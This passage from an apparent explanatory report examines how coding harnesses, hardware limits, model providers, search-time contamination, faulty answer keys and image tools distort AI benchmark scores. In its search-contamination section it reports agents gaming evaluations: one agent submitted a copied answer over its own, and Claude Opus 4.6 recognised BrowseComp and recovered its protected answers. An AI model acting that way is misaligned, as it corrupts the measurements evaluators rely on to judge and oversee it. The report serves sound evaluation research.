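| Software repair | Claude Code | +14.4% | No |
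| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | Yes |

On the repairs, Codex combined several operations into one script, and its average number of tool calls fell from 22.9 to 17.1. Its scripts also returned less unneeded text. Claude made slightly more calls than before and wrote 40% more output, partly because it had to write a program for every edit that its usual editing tool would have handled. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one setup failed. On the tasks that every setup solved, its cost rose only 4.1%.

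Codex has no switch for turning off its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues told it in the prompt not to use it. It nearly always complied. The two agents also differ in both model and harness, so the experiment cannot show which of these made them respond differently. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that the model matters. In tests with four models, ready-made tools raised the success rates of models that were weak at using a command line, while the stronger ones did better and cost less with the command line alone.

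### Models trained inside a harness

A model may do well in a harness because it was trained with that harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested open models whose developers had trained them further on successful runs from the OpenHands harness. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
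| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego scored only 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model can repair software.

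Still, most of the training carried over. Outside OpenHands, the trained models beat the originals in five of six cases. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the trained models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three harnesses themselves.

Large developers can go further and adapt the model and harness to each other. Gundlach and colleagues speculate, based on Claude Code's very high scores with Claude models on CORE-Bench, that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. Outsiders could not easily copy the result, because they cannot train Claude.

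Liu and Han's results suggest that Claude Code gives Claude a small advantage at most. On the 45 hard repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was ahead by about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Joint training might matter more on other kinds of task, or it might have made Claude better at using tools in any harness.

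### The machine and the provider

Scores can change even if the model, tools and harness are identical, because the tools run on machines with limited memory and time. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six levels of computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

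Part of the rise came from fewer crashes. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could end a run, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. But raising the limits to three times the recommended level removed most of these errors without clearly raising the score, since the model would have failed many of those tasks anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than errors fell, because the model could use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and were unaffected.

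The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on agentic leaderboards unless the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set resource levels for version 4.0, which also allows eight hours per task. Leading models now rarely run out of time.

Results can also depend on which company hosts the model, because companies that offer the same open-weight model do not always run it the same way. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2's performance is inconsistent across providers. It released a test that, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.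 The test therefore measures agreement with Moonshot, which also sells access to the model, and a provider's tool calls could differ without being wrong.

One cause is the chat template, which turns the conversation and tool descriptions into the exact text a model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces tool-calling failures in Kimi K2 to its templates and recommends versions with later fixes. Willison notes that tool calling is especially vulnerable because models learn specific conventions in training that a provider may not reproduce exactly.

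Providers can also change the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues found that some replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. They also warn that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, could by default send requests to copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions. Vats and Golev used OpenRouter with its default routing, so some of the differences they attribute to harnesses could come from providers.

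### Which harness should a benchmark use?

Evaluators can give every model the same harness, test each model in its developer's own harness, or try several harnesses and keep the best score. The right choice depends on whether they want to compare models, predict performance in use, or estimate the best performance they can get from a model.

A common harness is best for comparing models because it gives every model the same instructions, tools and budget, but it may suit some models better than others. Shi and colleagues observed that GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's Codex. From their reading of the runs, they also suggest that Terminus-2, which has no built-in step for checking and correcting work, puts models at a disadvantage on tasks that need several rounds of revision.

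Testing each model in its developer's harness comes closer to what customers get and avoids penalising the model for an unfamiliar calling protocol. But the result measures the model and harness together, so a lead may come from either. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore lists Terminal-Bench results by both model and harness. Evaluators with enough resources can follow Shi and colleagues and run both kinds of harness to see whether a model's lead holds in both.

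Risk assessment concerns the most a model can be elicited to do, so the best result from several harnesses is the most informative. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five harnesses on a set of software issues. The best harness solved 147 issues, and the five together solved 184 different issues. The paper describes the other 37 as issues that a better harness could recover. Some of them may reflect extra attempts, because five runs in the same harness would also solve more different issues than one run.

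Keeping the best score also inflates it. Liu and Han's 13% rate of changed outcomes implies that a model's score on 45 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points from run to run:

√(0.13 / (2 × 45)) = 0.038

Even if three harnesses were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about 3 points above the true average. Evaluators can avoid this by using some tasks to choose the harness and reporting its score on others. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, uses this method to test whether choosing a harness for each model beats using one for all of them.

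## What goes wrong when the tool is web search?

The most careful harness comparisons ran offline, so the web could not affect their results. A model that searches the web during a test reads pages the evaluator has never checked. Some contain the test itself, some change or disappear between runs, and some correctly contradict the benchmark's official answers.

### When a search finds the test

Search-time contamination can affect a model that never saw the test in training, because the search supplies clues to the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They tested three search agents from Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research.

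The leaks came from Hugging Face, a public site where researchers share datasets. The official copy of Humanity's Last Exam there has restricted access, but other users had reposted the questions and answers without restrictions. Each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the exam's questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copied dataset, and submitted the copied one.

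On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents scored higher on questions they had found copies of, but those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which suggests that the copies had helped.

The effect on the overall score is much smaller. Sonar Pro found copies for 84 of the 2,500 questions. If each was worth 15 percentage points:

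84 / 2,500 × 15 = 0.5 points

Even if all 84 answers had changed from wrong to right, the score would have risen by only 3.4 points. Han and colleagues argue that a few points can matter on this exam, where o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points. The estimated half-point would not have closed that gap, but it could reorder models with closer scores.

The true amount of contamination could be higher, because the detector covered only Hugging Face. It flagged pages whose address contained "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name, so it missed copies on blogs, in papers and on other hosting sites. It could also flag unrelated pages, because the short form for Humanity's Last Exam was "hle", which also appears in "athlete". Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, but they may have found leaks elsewhere.

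### What the five search conditions isolate

To look beyond individual pages, Han and colleagues ran the Perplexity agents under five conditions.

| Condition | What the agent can search | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The starting point for comparison |
| No search | Nothing | Everything that search adds, including leaks |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | The contribution of that one site |
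| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | How far that site can raise the score by itself |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the benchmark's release | The contribution of later pages, including copies of the test |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its SimpleQA score. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on both tests far less than turning search off did. The date cutoff also lowered both scores but left them well above the scores without search, so much of the useful material was older than the benchmarks. GPQA scores barely changed under any condition.

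The effect of the date cutoff is the hardest to interpret. The cutoff excludes pages published after a benchmark's release, which include copies of the test but also new research a model could legitimately use. Perplexity's filter also relies on each page's recorded date, which can be missing. The fall in score could therefore overstate or understate contamination.

### When a model recognises the test

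OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions designed to have short answers that are very hard to find but easy to check. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on it after running a better check for cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the corrections for two setups, including a multi-agent one in which a coordinating agent delegates the research to other agents.

| Setup | Flagged solutions | Share of questions | Original score (%) | Corrected score (%) |
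|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | 0.24% | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| Multi-agent | 11 | 0.87% | 86.81 | 86.57 |

Nine of the 11 multi-agent cases were ordinary leaks. In the other two, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified it as BrowseComp and recovered its protected answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. In four cases, the model ended up searching only for the test and never gave a usable response, so recognising a test can lower a score as well as raise it.

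The multi-agent setup had 11 flagged solutions and the single-agent setup had three, but both scores fell by 0.24 points because Anthropic handled the two setups differently. It marked the three single-agent solutions as wrong. For the multi-agent setup, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen to 85.94%.

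Marking the solution wrong is simpler and cheaper, but running the questions again gives a better estimate of ability, because a model that found a leaked answer might also have solved the problem without it.

Corrections of this size can matter when leading models have similar scores. Steel.dev (2026) lists later BrowseComp scores of 91.2% for Kimi K3 and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, a difference of about five questions.

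### How much do leaks raise scores?

A page that looks suspicious may not help the model at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separated three kinds of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include an address associated with the benchmark or with a site that hosts test questions.
- **Question context:** a page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the official answer.
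- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and the answer.

Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, answered six sets of medical questions in a test. On four sets, it did better on questions where it had seen a suspicious web address, but on the other two it did worse. Retrieving an explicit answer had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it retrieved an explicit answer and 79% of the time just after.

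MedMCQA also had the most leaks, and the agent retrieved explicit answers for almost a quarter of its questions. Search raised the agent's score on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%, but some of that gain came from leaks. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right. Without the leaks, it might have done as well on them as it did on the other questions (about 85%), or only as well as it did overall without search (72.5%). On those assumptions, leaks contributed between 2.5 and 5.4 points of the 14.9-point gain from search.

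Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where it saw no suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which can add at most 2 points to the score. The rest of the gap may reflect undetected leaks or differences in difficulty.

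Many leaks can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could not have raised its score much.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks in five open agents on BrowseComp, then blocked the leaks and measured how far each score fell.

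| Agent | Runs with a leak (%) | Score before blocking (%) | Score after blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 63.4 | 58.3 |

Blocking did not change the order of these five agents, but Agents-A1 lost 5.1 points. Pang and colleagues had an interest in the result because they also introduce their own agent, which scored 61.6% and was behind Agents-A1 before the correction and ahead of it afterwards. Their figures are at least consistent, since the fall in accuracy on Agents-A1's leaked runs almost exactly accounts for the fall in its overall score.

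### The web changes between runs

Even without leaks, a test on the live web can vary from one run to the next because pages and search rankings change. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* that this can make a benchmark easier or harder over time. If a developer tests one model in March and its successor in September, part of any improvement in score may come from changes to the web.

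Researchers can also change what is on the web. Han and colleagues asked Hugging Face users to remove or restrict some of the copies they had found, and warned that this might make their own results harder to reproduce. Outsiders need full trajectories to check a result, but publishing them can leak answers to later models. Pang and colleagues found agents retrieving solutions that earlier agents had produced for the same questions.

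Evaluators can compare models more fairly by testing them at the same time and saving every page that each model reads, but a model tested a year later will still search a different web.

### Wrong answer keys

Search can also lead a model to the correct answer when the benchmark's answer key is wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, audited chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth were open to interpretation.

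In one question, the model must name the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element. Published tables of the noble gases found on Earth leave it out, so a model that finds such a table and answers from it gets no credit.

The way the developers selected questions probably made such errors more common. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key passes that filter if the models answer it correctly. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps all 5 faulty questions but only 19 sound ones:

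5 / (5 + 19) = 21%

An error rate of 5% has become 21%, even though nobody wrote a bad question on purpose.

Errors in the answer key and search-time contamination make each other worse. If 29 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that always follows the best evidence might score only 71%, while one that copies the leaked key would score 100%.

The 29% estimate is open to dispute. FutureHouse used its own AI agent as well as human experts, and many of the questions concern details on which specialists disagree. The exam's developers later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, which also covers subjects such as mathematics. Still, 29% of the 321 questions is about 93, or 3.7% of the exam. Han and colleagues found leaked copies for a similar share of questions.

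### How well do blocklists work?

Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam covered both search results and page fetching. Pang and colleagues also blocked search queries that named a benchmark.

However, evaluators cannot list copies they do not know about. Some developers add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that makes copies easier to find. But Han and colleagues found that people had removed the string from some copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

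In other cases, the answers leak from a legitimate source. Valyu Deep Research had no detected leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, possibly because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Blocking PubMed would remove the leaks along with the evidence that a researcher should consult.

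A blocklist also has no effect on what a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without any retrieval. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a figure as high as 44.5% among the agents it covers. It also reports that more than half of the agents' search queries came from their own guesses rather than from leads they had found. A model may therefore score well on BrowseComp partly by using search to confirm answers it had already guessed. Testing the model without tools shows how many questions this could affect.

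### Can a date limit keep out later information?

Another remedy is to restrict search to pages from before the test's release. Researchers also use date limits when they ask models to "forecast" events that have already happened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works on about 390 forecasting questions, setting the limit to the day each question opened and retrieving roughly 100 pages per question.

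On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had a page that directly gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. There were four main causes:

- The site had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article had links to recent news beside it.
- The page gave a wrong or outdated date for its last update.
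- A page covering later years did not mention an event, which implied that it had not happened.

These leaks made forecasts much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. Search had found the answer to all 93 questions in this test, so the result shows how much leaks help when they occur, not how much they improve an average forecasting score.

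Even with a perfect record of page dates, search rankings could still reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a search engine may rank old pages using information that became available later. An obscure report could appear near the top because its subject later became famous.

Date limits may work better against copies of a benchmark, which people often post as new pages. But they exclude legitimate new research, so they are a poor choice for testing whether a model can find current information.

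### What can a trajectory audit catch?

Evaluators can also check transcripts for leaks after a run. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, using both a model's flags and human review, but later corrections showed that the first automated checks had missed some leaks.

On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the explicit answer leaks that human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) uses automated flags more cautiously, treating them only as leads until a person has checked the original source. It records missing evidence as "unknown" rather than assuming that there was no leak.

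An audit also needs access to what the model read, but commercial research agents often return only a report and a list of URLs. Even with full access, finding a leaked answer in a trajectory does not prove that the model used it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a more direct test in which the agent receives either the correct value or a comparable wrong one. If scores rise only with the correct value, the agent is probably relying on the supplied information.

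### BrowseComp-Plus: a web that stays the same

A fixed document collection deals with both leaks and changing pages. Every model searches the same saved documents, and the evaluator controls the retriever, the software that chooses which documents to return for each query. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a collection for BrowseComp.

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues gave both to OpenAI's o3 and asked it to find evidence for each clue. The model failed for 124 of the 1,266 questions. Another 137 were excluded because at least one page could not be downloaded. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence for the remaining 1,005, and 830 questions passed.

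To make the search difficult, the team added documents that looked relevant but did not help. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team collected the Google results. The final collection has 100,195 documents, averaging 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distracting ones per question.

Chen and colleagues then varied the model and the retriever separately. One retriever, BM25, is a long-established method that matches words in a query to words in a document. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that compares the meaning of the query with that of the document, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words. Both returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five best matches.

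| Model | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| SearchR1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
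| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 |

The better retriever raised every model's score, more than doubling several, and changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fourth with BM25 but eighth with the better retriever, behind the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing products could be even more misleading, because they may use different retrievers. GPT-4.1 with the better retriever beat gpt-oss-120b with BM25, although gpt-oss-120b scored higher whenever both used the same retriever.

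The model still mattered more than the retriever. With the better retriever, scores ranged from 10.4% to 70.1% across models, partly because some models searched far more than others. GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one despite instructions to use the tool. When Chen and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question and its score rose from 13.4% to 34.6%.

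An oracle test separated searching from reading by giving models all the evidence documents for each question. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 93.5%, while Qwen3-32B's reached 83.3%. The gap between them shrank from 25 points to 10, so most of Qwen3-32B's disadvantage came from failing to find the evidence.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models score far higher. The design is more useful than the ranking because it lets evaluators change one part of the search system at a time.

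### What a fixed collection gives up

The collection covers only about two-thirds of the original questions, and questions were more likely to be kept if o3 could find evidence when given the answer. Some of the hardest searches may therefore be missing.

The model also saw less of each page than a person would, because the main test showed it only the opening of each document. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Testing on saved text also leaves out much of ordinary browsing, such as search forms and pages that update, and cannot measure whether a model finds recent news. Because the collection contains evidence for every question, the test is a poor measure of whether a model stops searching when it should.

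The collection's small size is another limitation. Chen and colleagues added general web pages to bring it to 9.8 million documents, almost 100 times the original number. They concluded that the larger collection did not change the ranking of the retrievers or models they tested. However, Qwen3-32B's gain from the better retriever fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this check on only two weak models, so it is unclear how much the gains in the table depend on using a small collection.

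Larger collections are now available. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the test in which agents search 553 million web documents from a collection built independently of the benchmark. This is closer to the scale of real search while keeping the documents fixed. Live search is more realistic but harder to control and reproduce, as *CAFE* (2026) notes. A fixed collection is usually better for scientific comparisons between models, but evaluators still need live search to predict how well a product will work for its customers.

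### The same model with different search engines

Live tests can also vary one part at a time. OpenRouter's *HLE* (2026) tests two models on text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, changing the search engine and the maximum number of search turns. The models see only excerpts from the results and cannot open pages or run code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
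|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 75.3 | 71.7 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 68.5 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 60.1 | 65.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 70.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 66.0 | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 64.0 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 57.9 | 64.3 | 66.4 |

With 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points higher with Perplexity than with Parallel. But the Perplexity score comes from only 84 questions and the Parallel score from 595, so the difference has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The dip in Claude's Perplexity score at five turns is also probably noise. Perplexity beat Parallel with both models at every budget, which is more persuasive than any single comparison but doesn't show why Perplexity did better.

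One possible reason is that Perplexity finds more leaked answers. OpenRouter does not mention a blocklist, and Perplexity's agents retrieved copies of this exam in 2025. OpenRouter argues that comparisons between search setups remain meaningful even if a model has memorised some questions, because each comparison uses the same model. That is reasonable for memorised answers, but not for search-time contamination, because one engine may return a leaked page that another does not.

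Both problems would be fairly cheap to reduce. Running all 2,158 text-only questions with each engine would cut the margin of error to less than 3 points. The most accurate setup would cost about $1,000, at $0.46 per question. Repeating the runs with known copies blocked would show whether Perplexity's lead depends on those copies.

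## Do image tools improve visual reasoning?

An image tool usually gives a model another view of a picture it already has, whereas a search tool can give it information it never had, so it is less obvious why an image tool should raise a score.

### What an image tool returns

The most common image operations are cropping and enlarging a region, rotating the picture, raising its brightness or contrast, and drawing lines or labels on it. Some harnesses offer a fixed cropping tool that takes coordinates from the model, while others offer a Python interpreter in which the model can write code for any operation.

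Either way, the tool returns a new image, which the model encodes as tokens and adds to the context alongside the original picture. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, found that each returned image added about half a second of processing for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Other tools interpret part of the image for the model. The set in *ToolVision* (2026) includes software that reads text, estimates depth, and detects, outlines and counts objects. A model given a transcript of a sign doesn't have to read the sign itself, as it would if given a crop. A gain from text-reading software is therefore weaker evidence about the model's own vision than a gain from cropping.

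### Why a crop can reveal more detail

Large images often shrink before they reach a model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, used software that limited the longest side of an image to 8,000 pixels and could reduce it to 2,048 if the file was still too large. Suppose a photograph measures 8,000 × 6,000 pixels and contains a sign 200 pixels wide and 40 high. After the larger reduction:

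- scale = 2,048 / 8,000 = 0.256
- whole picture = 2,048 × 1,536 pixels
- sign = about 51 × 10 pixels

Lettering less than 10 pixels high is hard to read. If the cropping tool has the original file, it can cut out a region of 1,600 × 1,200 pixels around the sign. This region is small enough to send without shrinking it, so the sign arrives at its full 200 × 40 pixels, about 15 times as many pixels as before. If the tool has only the reduced copy, it can enlarge the sign but can't restore the lost detail, though some models may find the bigger letters easier to read.

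Cropping an image also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Enlarging a chemical spectrum may show exactly where a peak lies, but the model still has to know which bond produces a peak there. When Han and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of 28 models by main cause, imprecise reading of the image accounted for a median of 33.4%. Relying on a familiar pattern instead of what the picture showed accounted for another 21.5%. Image tools are well suited to fixing the first kind of error, but a model can still make the second kind when the crop is sharp.

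### Results from Science Edge Evaluation

Science Edge Evaluation has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts based them on laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. Han and colleagues tested 11 of the 28 models without tools and with their providers' search and code tools. The code tools let models crop, measure and process the images.

| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Tool gain (points) |
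|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (search only) | 54.9 | 56.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 54.5 | +1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 53.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 52.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3 | 48.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4 | 48.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.8 | 47.8 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 47.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6 | 45.5 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6 | 43.5 | +4.9 |
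| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9 | 40.8 | +5.9 |

Every model scored higher with tools, by about 4 points on average, but the three strongest barely improved. With tools, GPT-6 Astra got 53 questions right that it had missed without them, but missed 52 that it had got right. Chance alone could explain its gain and those of Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Han and colleagues then examined the questions on which a model's result changed. A language model proposed a cause for each change, and experts checked it. Across the 11 models, tools played a substantive part in 708 of the 1,150 corrections and 250 of the 681 new errors. That leaves 442 corrections and 431 new errors with no clear link to a tool. These two counts are nearly equal, as expected if they came from ordinary variation between runs, so the division between tool-related and other changes looks reasonable.

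Image tools accounted for fewer than half of the corrections. Of the 706 that Han and colleagues could assign to a category, 48.2% came from looking up a fact, 37.3% from analysing the image with code, and the rest from cross-checking information or from calculation. The tool gains in the table therefore combine the effects of fact lookup and image analysis, and only runs with code but no search could separate them.

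The gains of different models are hard to compare because each model used its own provider's tools. Gemini 4 Argon could not run code, so its small gain does not show whether cropping would help it. For the other models, a larger gain could be due to the provider's search engine, code environment or call limits.

The runs without tools also varied. Some used a different interface from the runs with tools, and the records don't show how much reasoning effort GPT-5.5 used in its published baseline. That baseline has 461 correct answers, but another saved file for the model has 477. Using the second figure would reduce GPT-5.5's gain with tools from 7.6 points to 6.2.

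### Benchmarks that require image operations

Some benchmarks consist of tasks that are hard to solve by looking at the picture once. For *TIR-Bench*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,215 questions of 13 types and ran OpenAI's o3 on them with and without a code interpreter. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | No tools (%) | With code (%) | Tool gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
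| Find the odd characters in a field of near-identical ones | 4.0 | 64.0 | +60.0 |
| Read text in a rotated image | 8.3 | 53.3 | +45.0 |
| Work out how far a picture has been turned | 33.3 | 77.3 | +44.0 |
| Find a small detail in a large picture | 47.5 | 57.5 | +10.0 |
| Reassemble a jigsaw | 10.8 | 16.4 | +5.6 |
| Read a measuring instrument | 17.5 | 21.3 | +3.8 |
| Estimate how much of a picture an object fills | 34.2 | 31.7 | −2.5 |
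| All 13 tasks | 26.9 | 46.0 | +19.1 |

The overall gain of 19.1 points is large, but gains vary greatly by task. Rotating a page of text takes one line of code and leaves the reading to the model. On the odd-character task, a program can compare the pixels itself, so a correct answer may require little vision. In one jigsaw that o3 solved, it inspected pieces for about 55 rounds without success, then wrote a program that tried more than 36,000 arrangements.

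o3 gained only three questions out of 80 on reading instruments, even though cropping is an obvious way to help with that task. It lost only three out of 120 on the last task, which could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that this last task requires software that outlines objects, which o3 did not have.

They also trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to read rotated text. One learned to turn the image upright before reading it, and it improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 15,000 examples. The other learned to read the rotated image directly and showed no such improvement. For this task, at least, turning the image upright first seems to make the problem easier to learn.

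The best score at release was 46.0%, by o3. On August 20, 2026, AnotherWrapper, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Qwen3.6 Plus first with 61.6%. A similar site, LLM Stats, had results for only four models in June, all reported by the models' developers. These lists are too short to show what the strongest current models can do.

VisualToolBench, from Scale AI, comes closer to everyday use. Guo, Tyagi and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Seeing* (2025) to test whether models can edit and enhance images to find important details. According to Scale Labs, the company's research site, it has 1,204 open-ended tasks, about half of which take several turns of conversation. In one, the model must find the beam with the most reinforcing bars in an engineering image, count the bars and calculate their total cross-sectional area. A response passes only if it meets the most important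 points on a marking list.

The best model at release, a reasoning version of GPT-5, passed 18.68% of the tasks. OpenAI's models benefited from a variety of image operations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve with tools. These results date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. A low pass rate also does not show that a model misread the images, since it could have read every dimension correctly and then used the wrong formula.

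### Does training improve tool use or the model itself?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach vision models to crop images. A higher score after training could mean that the model has become better at cropping or at reading images without any tool.

Ma and colleagues, whose method for dividing a tool gain into gains and harms appeared earlier, separated these effects by testing models repeatedly during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with a cropping tool, and Qwen3-VL, which had. At each of 21 checkpoints, they ran six benchmarks with and without the tool. The improvement with tools then has two parts:

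improvement with tools = improvement without tools + change in tool gain

Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 60% without tools and from 52% to 64% with them. Of the 12-point improvement with tools, 10 points remain when the tools are removed, and the other 2 come from the increase in the tool gain from 2 points to 4.

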